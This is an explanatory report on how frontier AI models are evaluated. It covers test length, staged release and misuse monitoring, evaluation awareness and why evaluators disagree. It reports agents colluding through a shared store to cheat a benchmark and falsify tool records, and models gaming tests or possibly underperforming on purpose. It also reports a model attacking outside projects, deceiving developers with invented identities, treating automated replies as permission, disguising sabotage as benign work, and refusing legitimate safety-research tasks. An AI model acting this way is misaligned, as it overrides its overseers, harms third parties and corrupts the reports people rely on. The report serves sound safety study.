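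OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, on a hacking benchmark that required each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the benchmark scored their work.

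The agents divided up the work. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a task that traced back to it. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's results, even in a very long run.

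Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this, however many tests were run, because a lone agent has no other agent to recruit it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that doing so was outside their task. The board also served as a shared memory. Agents that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July had no history of their own, but they could read what earlier agents had worked out and continue from there.

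The agents influenced one another, so the incident is closer to one trial than to 1,200 and is weak evidence of how often such a thing would happen again. The investigators had only six days on site and could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. These limitations matter more for the explanation of the agents' behavior than for the basic counts, which come mostly from a copy of the board.

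To look for this behaviour deliberately, evaluators would have to run many agents together, give them something to share, include impossible tasks, and keep the experiment off the internet. The impossible tasks, at least, fit into a short assessment, and Apollo Research had already used one on GPT-5.5.

### The case for keeping tests short

Long tests require more computation than their length suggests. A model must process the earlier messages each time it replies, so a conversation with 50 replies involves processing about 25 times as much text as 50 separate prompts, unless the software stores the text it has already processed. Long conversations also have too many possible paths to test them all. Salmani and Lewis stopped their full set of short conversations at the sixth reply because every further message doubles the number of paths, and five more replies would have meant about two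 million.

Long conversations and long runs are also harder to control. Evaluators can give two models the same 2,000 prompts, but each model will have a different conversation with a simulated user. If the simulated user gives up easily, the model looks safe. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system and then to many agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". On a fixed budget, evaluators can also do fewer long runs than short ones, which makes the error bars wider.

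Long tests can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. After incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the ones that give models internet access, according to Ryan. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the tests less like the work agents do after release.

Short tests still catch many problems. In Cisco's testing, 65% of single-prompt attacks succeeded against Nova Micro. SecureBio found the drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals using only ready-made questions. Anthropic recommends that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and keep the ones a model reliably passes to check for later regressions.

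Long and short tests work best together. Long runs are good for discovering failures, and once a failure is known, an evaluator can often save the conversation or run up to the point just before it and start a short test from there. OpenAI did something similar when it had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to recorded conversations. Such a test includes a long history but requires the model to generate only one reply. However, the history comes from another model, and the new model might never have reached that situation.

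### What staged release and monitoring add

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Suppose 1,000 people have 30 conversations each. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of happening at least once in those 30,000. Few evaluators could run that many realistic conversations in a week, and real users also bring their own goals and habits.

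However, somebody has to notice the failure. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses on live conversations. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation is harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the monitor in the example above also caught 78% of failures, the chance of noticing at least one would fall from 95% to about 90%.

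False alarms are the bigger burden at full scale. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so reviewers depend heavily on the priority score. The 78% is also measured against another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. They don't say how much, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it, but no test before release could have produced this kind of finding.

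Monitoring also leaves less time for repairs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for continuous audits throughout a system's life. It notes that a developer who finds a fault in a deployed model must fix it before there is time to retrain the whole model. The first users may be unrepresentative too. OpenAI's staff were unlikely to attack the long-horizon model, so their experience showed what it did by itself but little about what a criminal could get from it.

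A staged release protects people only if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI could suspend its long-horizon model because it ran on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI, Meta and Google published the weights of the three models that Salmani and Lewis tested, so they can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Developers have to test models like these in long conversations and long runs before release.

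## What is a result worth if the model recognises the test?

Even a long, realistic test provides little evidence about real use unless the model behaves in the test as it would after release. That is less certain when the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

### Stated and unstated awareness

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes this reasoning includes a remark such as "This appears to be a test" (an example from *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). Researchers call this verbalized awareness. Awareness is unverbalized when the model has recognised the test but does not mention it in its reasoning.

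Evaluators usually measure how often a model recognises a test by having a second AI model search its reasoning for remarks about being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that this gives only a lower bound. If the measured rate falls from one model to the next, the newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less often.

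The second explanation seems to fit Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI counted how often it and two earlier models mentioned a test unprompted, and then asked them to identify tests. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card:

| Model | Mentions a test unprompted | Identifies a single test when asked | Picks the test out of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
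| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at spotting tests and the least likely to mention them. The figures for single tests depend partly on how readily a model calls anything a test. The figures for pairs avoid this problem, because guessing would always give 50%, and they also show Opus 4.6 to be the best at spotting tests.

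In other models, stated awareness has been rising. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave a rate of 20.6% for an experimental OpenAI model, compared with 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models come from different companies, so the gap does not show how much awareness grew during one training run. Hobbhahn thinks the experimental model's awareness came mostly from training meant to make it more capable. If so, developers will keep producing it without trying to. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found a year later that 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra contained stated awareness, compared with 27.7% from GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%.

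### Why more trials do not help

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 20% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of an evaluator's trials, the measured rate will be about 2%. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 gives a much more precise estimate of the 2%, but the evaluator is no closer to the 20%. In general:

measured rate = (share of trials recognised × failure rate in those) + (share not recognised × failure rate in those)

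The evaluator needs the failure rate in trials the model did not recognise as tests, but observes only the overall rate. This is a problem even when no failures occur. Three thousand trials without a failure normally put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 300 trials were informative, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the results set no limit.

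A different test helps only if the model does not recognise it either. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that a cautious model has the easier task, because it can assume that everything is a test until it sees compelling evidence of real use. The post's example, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a model that treats everything as a test until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has factored that number, so no evaluator can put its factors into a test. The post concludes that evaluators who rely on behavioural tests, without further training of the model, need a separate reason to believe that the model isn't gaming the tests.

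That example is extreme, but much cruder gaming would also spoil a test. For instance, a model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could do badly on purpose.

### How far awareness changes behaviour

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes recognising a test from acting strategically on that recognition, which it calls evaluation gaming. Only gaming makes the test results misleading, and the evidence on how often it happens is mixed.

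The clearest evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

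Other models have responded less. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with published weights. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' internal signs of test awareness and found that the effect on safety varied in size and direction.

Correlations between test awareness and good behaviour are easy to misread. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and that more awareness went with fewer covert actions overall. Differences between the test environments explained this link. For example, a contrived scenario might make a model more likely to mention a test and also give it less reason to misbehave. Awareness and good behaviour would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.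 Apollo Research still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere.

Recognising a test may even make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the task, including attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 where they ruled out its use more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it took the malicious actions only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI does not yet know whether this was the case. The institute also notes that in earlier incidents,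 other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task, so a model that is too quick to suspect a test can also be dangerous.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks for "any very long-term goal" beyond the task itself. A model that waits for proof of real use before pursuing such a goal therefore seems unlikely at present. This evidence doesn't cover a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check this particular task, which is closer to what the o3 experiment found. Mallen also said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic, writing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing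 the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

### The missing verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research faced this problem in late January 2026, when it received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model showed high levels of verbalized awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. The system card's summary, which Apollo co-wrote, states that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

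The experiments would take a long time because a team has to find out which details give a scenario away, replace them, run the scenario again and check whether the model is less aware that it is being tested. The team must also check that the new version still tests the behaviour it cares about. A benchmark that is ready before the model is available needs none of this work, but the model may recognise it as a test.

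"No verdict" is a different outcome from a pass. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a pass on a test with 60% sensitivity lowered the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 4.5%. No verdict leaves it at 10%. The preliminary result might be evidence that the model isn't so badly misaligned that it misbehaves even in obvious tests, but a reader who lists Apollo among the evaluators that "found no problems" is counting a test that didn't work in favour of release. A missing verdict isn't a failure either, since Apollo had not found that the model was dangerous.

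The case for the model's alignment therefore had to rest on other evidence. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its three working days, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result. Anthropic also relied on its own assessment. Its report claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company. METR (2026) reviewed the report and partly disputed it.

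*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic treated the missing verdict as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. "Footnote" is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave the episode its own section and wrote that the testing had not produced conclusive results. But the critic is right that the episode was informative, because it showed that an experienced evaluator's existing tests were no longer good enough for a new model.

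Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days, with high-throughput access and visible reasoning on two of them. It warned that, given the short window and Astra's high awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 17 cases show that Astra sometimes falsifies data, at least in a simulation. The low rate is harder to interpret. If Astra recognised half the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, it falsified labels in 0.34% of the others. If it recognised 99%, the rate in the others was 17%.

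### More realistic tests and replays

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use, but evaluators may have to do this repeatedly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, to tell real coding sessions from ordinary tasks run in UK AISI's harness. The models did little better than chance. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round with newer models, all of which could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. The harness may have been convincing but not the scenarios, which gave the model a reason and an opportunity for sabotage.

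That later round had 297 scenarios, and UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in any of them. It also started the models partway through a sabotage attempt that another model had begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning was about sabotage but it presented the work as benign. These tests can reveal differences between models that all score zero on the ordinary scenarios. But this situation may be rare in real use, so the evidence is less direct.

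Models may refuse to help evaluators write realistic tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 once refused to disguise test prompts on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations. On a set of reasonable safety research tasks, the model refused 14% of the time, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models.

Replaying real work avoids inventing a scenario. OpenAI, which had already replayed chat conversations with GPT-5.5, took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final turn of each, with another AI model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, and Sol received 73. To check realism, OpenAI had a judge model compare each Astra replay with the original session and pick the real one. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

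The replays were still somewhat recognisable. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness does not explain its better score, though unstated awareness might.

Anthropic reran 9,000 past coding requests with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. By the rule of three, this puts the 95% upper limit on the sabotage rate for requests of this kind at about 1 in 3,000. But ordinary requests seldom give a model much reason to commit sabotage, so replays show more about everyday behaviour than about behaviour in rare, tempting situations.

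### Suppressing awareness inside the model

White-box methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded the activations for pairs of prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two gives a direction associated with being in a test. Anthropic then pushed the activations the opposite way while it ran its evaluations, and in unrelated directions as a control.

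Suppressing one of the four test-related directions had a clear effect. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of an unmodified Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. In scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when the model mentioned tests substantially less often.

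Anthropic offers two readings of the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case a real criminal's request would raise the same suspicion. Anthropic also used another model to interpret the activations in the blackmail scenario and still found fairly high rates of unstated awareness, so the suppression was incomplete.

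*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) raises the related objection that reducing awareness as a whole is not a reliable target, because different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently.

Evaluators also need a way to check whether suppression worked, and Donnelly and colleagues found that the available methods are weak. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Ten simple classifiers and two newer families of methods all failed to predict the symbol reliably from the model's earlier activations. The researchers consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. It marked 99.7% of questions from one multiple-choice exam but only 5% of prompts from a set of harmful requests. A specially trained model may not represent awareness as commercial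 models do, but the failure is a reason not to treat a low reading from such methods as proof that a model was unaware.

### The argument over deeper access

Outside evaluators usually can't use white-box methods. In a May 2026 piece written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Apollo Research argues that evaluators without white-box access must assume that the model is always aware of being tested and that this materially affects their results. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unverbalized awareness at a rate of 6.5% and verbalized awareness at 0.8%. An outsider who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

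Apollo wants evaluators to have the model's full written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and its activations. If a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. More generally, a developer should give outsiders the kinds of access its own evaluators used, unless it can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 experiment supports its point, because running that experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

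Developers' main objections to deeper access concern trade secrets and security. Every additional person or connection with such access is another possible route for a leak, and a leak does more damage when the model is more capable. OpenAI now encrypts its Astra checkpoints and has tightened control over who can reach them. Apollo replies that developers can give deeper access and protect their secrets if the work takes place in isolated environments, but concedes that researchers still have to work out the technical details.

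Some items on Apollo's list pose a greater security risk than others. Raw activations reveal a lot about a model, but a developer could use the same kind of connection that evaluators use today to offer a version whose awareness of being tested is already suppressed. An evaluator with only three days could then run its existing tests on both versions and see whether the suppressed one behaved worse.

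## Why do evaluators disagree about the same model?

Two competent teams can publish opposite conclusions about a model without either having made a mistake. They may have tested different checkpoints, used different harnesses and budgets, counted the same runs by different rules, or had different graders judge them. Sometimes they accept the same facts but disagree about how much those facts prove. Another week of testing would resolve only some of these disagreements, so it helps to identify the source of a dispute first.

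### Different checkpoints

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results of attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards.

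The point about safeguards isn't relevant to capability, which UK AISI disabled them to measure. The point about the version could matter, but probably doesn't here. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one checkpoint. UK AISI could check this cheaply by repeating the test on the released version, since a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

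Even press reports of this one test give different figures. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, whereas TRT Haber gives 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, probably for the fastest run.

### Different setups and effort

The Zero Energy test also had a wrongly configured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then skip the outward-facing computers that UK AISI had meant them to break into first. A team that repeated the test without this fault might see fewer successes and would then seem to disagree with UK AISI about the models.

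Two evaluators can reach opposite conclusions because one stops investigating sooner than the other. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI later combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A team that stopped at the first judgement would have reported that the flaws could not be exploited.

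OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Sol did better than Astra in tests for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

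UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. This is a good reason not to expect a rate of 29.2% from the public product, but it doesn't explain the reversed ranking, because OpenAI also ran its comparison without production safeguards. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. OpenAI's system card reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for Sol, perhaps because it used a different mix of settings.

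UK AISI's test instead offered what looked like accidental internet access after earlier attempts at the task had failed. Another AI model simulated everything Astra encountered. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

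The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test infrastructure alone without learning the same restraint towards strangers' software projects. Skill may also play a part, because a weaker model could attempt as many attacks and complete fewer, although UK AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from Astra. The general claim in OpenAI's overview does conflict with UK AISI's result if a reader takes it to cover every situation. The full system card warns that a zero on the planted-answer test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary, and it includes UK AISI's early result of 60 attacks in 499 runs. The overview's seven points omit both the warning and the result.

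Those 60 attacks come to 12% of runs, well below 29.2%. UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure probably comes from a revised version of the test.

Which model looks safer depends on how common each kind of situation is. Suppose a share x of all temptations to leave the task resemble UK AISI's scenario and the rest resemble OpenAI's:

Astra's rate = 0.292x
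Sol's rate = 0.063x + 0.554(1 − x)

Astra would break its limits more often than Sol only if more than about 71% of the temptations resembled UK AISI's. Nobody knows the real share, and a simple rate treats all violations equally, even though an attack on a public software project can hurt far more people than one on a test server. A developer could at least run both tests on every new model and publish both results.

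### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule alone can change a result. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this metric does not measure how long the model can keep running.

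METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. It could treat those attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

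The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a strong model.

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures fairly shows what the model achieved within the rules, but may understate its ability, since a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving them out does no harm if the model cheated at random, but makes it look too capable if it cheated mainly on tasks it found hard. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, though this still makes some sense for hacking, where evaluators worry about a model's ability to find an unintended way in.

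Evaluators also define cheating differently. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. UK AISI uses a slightly broader definition, which includes shortcuts that a task should not permit even if no rule mentions them. UK AISI found that every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

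Evaluators can also report different rates from the same results because some count runs and others count actions. In one of its 2026 hacking evaluations, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, apparently in nine of its 43 runs. An evaluator counting runs could report that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, while one counting actions could report 40 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs.

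Graders also need a clear boundary to decide what counts as a violation. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. The agents also had live internet access for downloading tools. UK AISI, which had given them that access, intended everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits to attack, but a grader who had only the two lists would have to judge whether each system on neither list was off limits.

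### Different graders

When a test's answers can't be checked automatically, the result depends on who judges them. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought so, but at first three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objects that the follow-up may have put pressure on them. Or they may have misunderstood the question the first time. Asking some of those who had answered "no" to reconsider too would have helped to separate the two explanations.

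AI graders now do much of this work, and evaluators need to know how well they agree with people and with each other. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when the behaviour is rare, because two graders who almost never flag anything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Anthropic's self-assessment monitor detects 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as harmful, with a 1% false alarm rate. If the classifier flags one conversation in 1,000, the two agree on 98.98% of conversations. But because both flag so few, chance alone would produce 98.83% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.13, even though the monitor finds most of what the classifier finds. Readers would therefore learn very little from "99% agreement" in a system card, and a developer should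 publish the detection rate and the false alarm rate instead.

Grading procedures can also change between models. METR found 5 cheating runs when it measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 for Opus 4.6, but it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and regrading a sample of the old runs with the new procedure would show how much. UK AISI has also published a statistical framework that estimates an AI grader's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main question.

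### The same facts, different standards

Evaluators who argue about whether a model "can attack hardened systems" may actually disagree about what "hardened" means. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra refers to attacks on "many well-protected systems". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Three months later, Astra broke into Zero Energy, which has also been called hardened, although it had no human defenders and UK AISI had to turn off one of the Windows protections.

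Evaluators can also appear to agree when their conclusions differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below High, the lower of its two thresholds for AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that Sol was below Critical, the higher threshold, which does not confirm OpenAI's classification.

Evaluators can disagree about whether a fact is good or bad news. Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found this somewhat reassuring. METR reasoned that if OpenAI noticed and reported these fairly obvious faults, it would probably also notice a more dangerous tendency, such as systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

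Ten weeks later, OpenAI presented lower rates of misbehaviour in Astra as evidence of better alignment. It also reported that Astra had become less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The lower rates could therefore mean that Astra behaves better, that it is harder to catch, or both. METR's concern is reasonable for a model whose reasoning has become less informative, though its argument has the weakness of leaving developers no easy way to show improvement by testing. METR thinks that only deep access to a developer's internal systems could resolve the concern.

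### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report

The most detailed published disagreement about inference concerns Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considers eight ways this could happen, including sabotage of safety research, hidden back doors in code, poisoned training data for future models and manipulation of government decisions. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with that conclusion but disputed much of the argument for it.

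Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report on 11 February 2026, six days after the model's release. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. For most claims, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether it agreed with the claim.

METR also graded each problem by its consequences. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a particular claim but still leaves the key conclusion standing. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion itself, and METR found none. Its verdicts on the four general claims were:

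| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
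| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR's doubts about the third claim reduce the value of the second. METR accepted that Anthropic's assessment had found no dangerous goals, but was unsure it would have found any that existed. The model could probably recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour that was discovered elsewhere, so it might have missed more. Three of the eight routes relied on the same assessment, and METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk from those was low.

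METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The staff survey was the main evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR wanted Anthropic to make predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

METR dropped several issues after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, it had criticised Anthropic for not publishing the model's score on a test of deliberately rare misbehaviour, but dropped the point when Anthropic told it that the score was low. METR also downgraded another issue from significant to minor. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR worried less after learning, among other things,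 that people had done a basic check of the unscanned environments and had not found them more worrying than the others.

In the correspondence, Anthropic also told METR that one of its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological flaws and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less concerned about the model's ability to sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

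These private exchanges clear up misunderstandings efficiently, but outsiders can't check the answers. METR marked the issues it had dropped or downgraded based on private information, which at least lets readers see where they have to take its word. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use that right, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information. Still, published agreement is somewhat weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked a harsher review.

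METR could accept the conclusion while doubting the argument, without contradicting itself, because it had other evidence. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. This evidence reasonably supports a judgement made in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. It is also indirect, since many of the eight routes involve Anthropic's internal use of the model, and a few weeks without major incidents are weak evidence about rare events.

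### Comparisons designed to find differences

Evaluators learn more from a disagreement when they plan the comparison in advance. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some outside safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent built on Claude held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and Claude Opus 4 scored them, usually without being told which model it was grading.

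Anthropic found its own models no better overall than OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues rank o4-mini with o3 in their overall summary but group it with the weaker models on many of the conversation measures.

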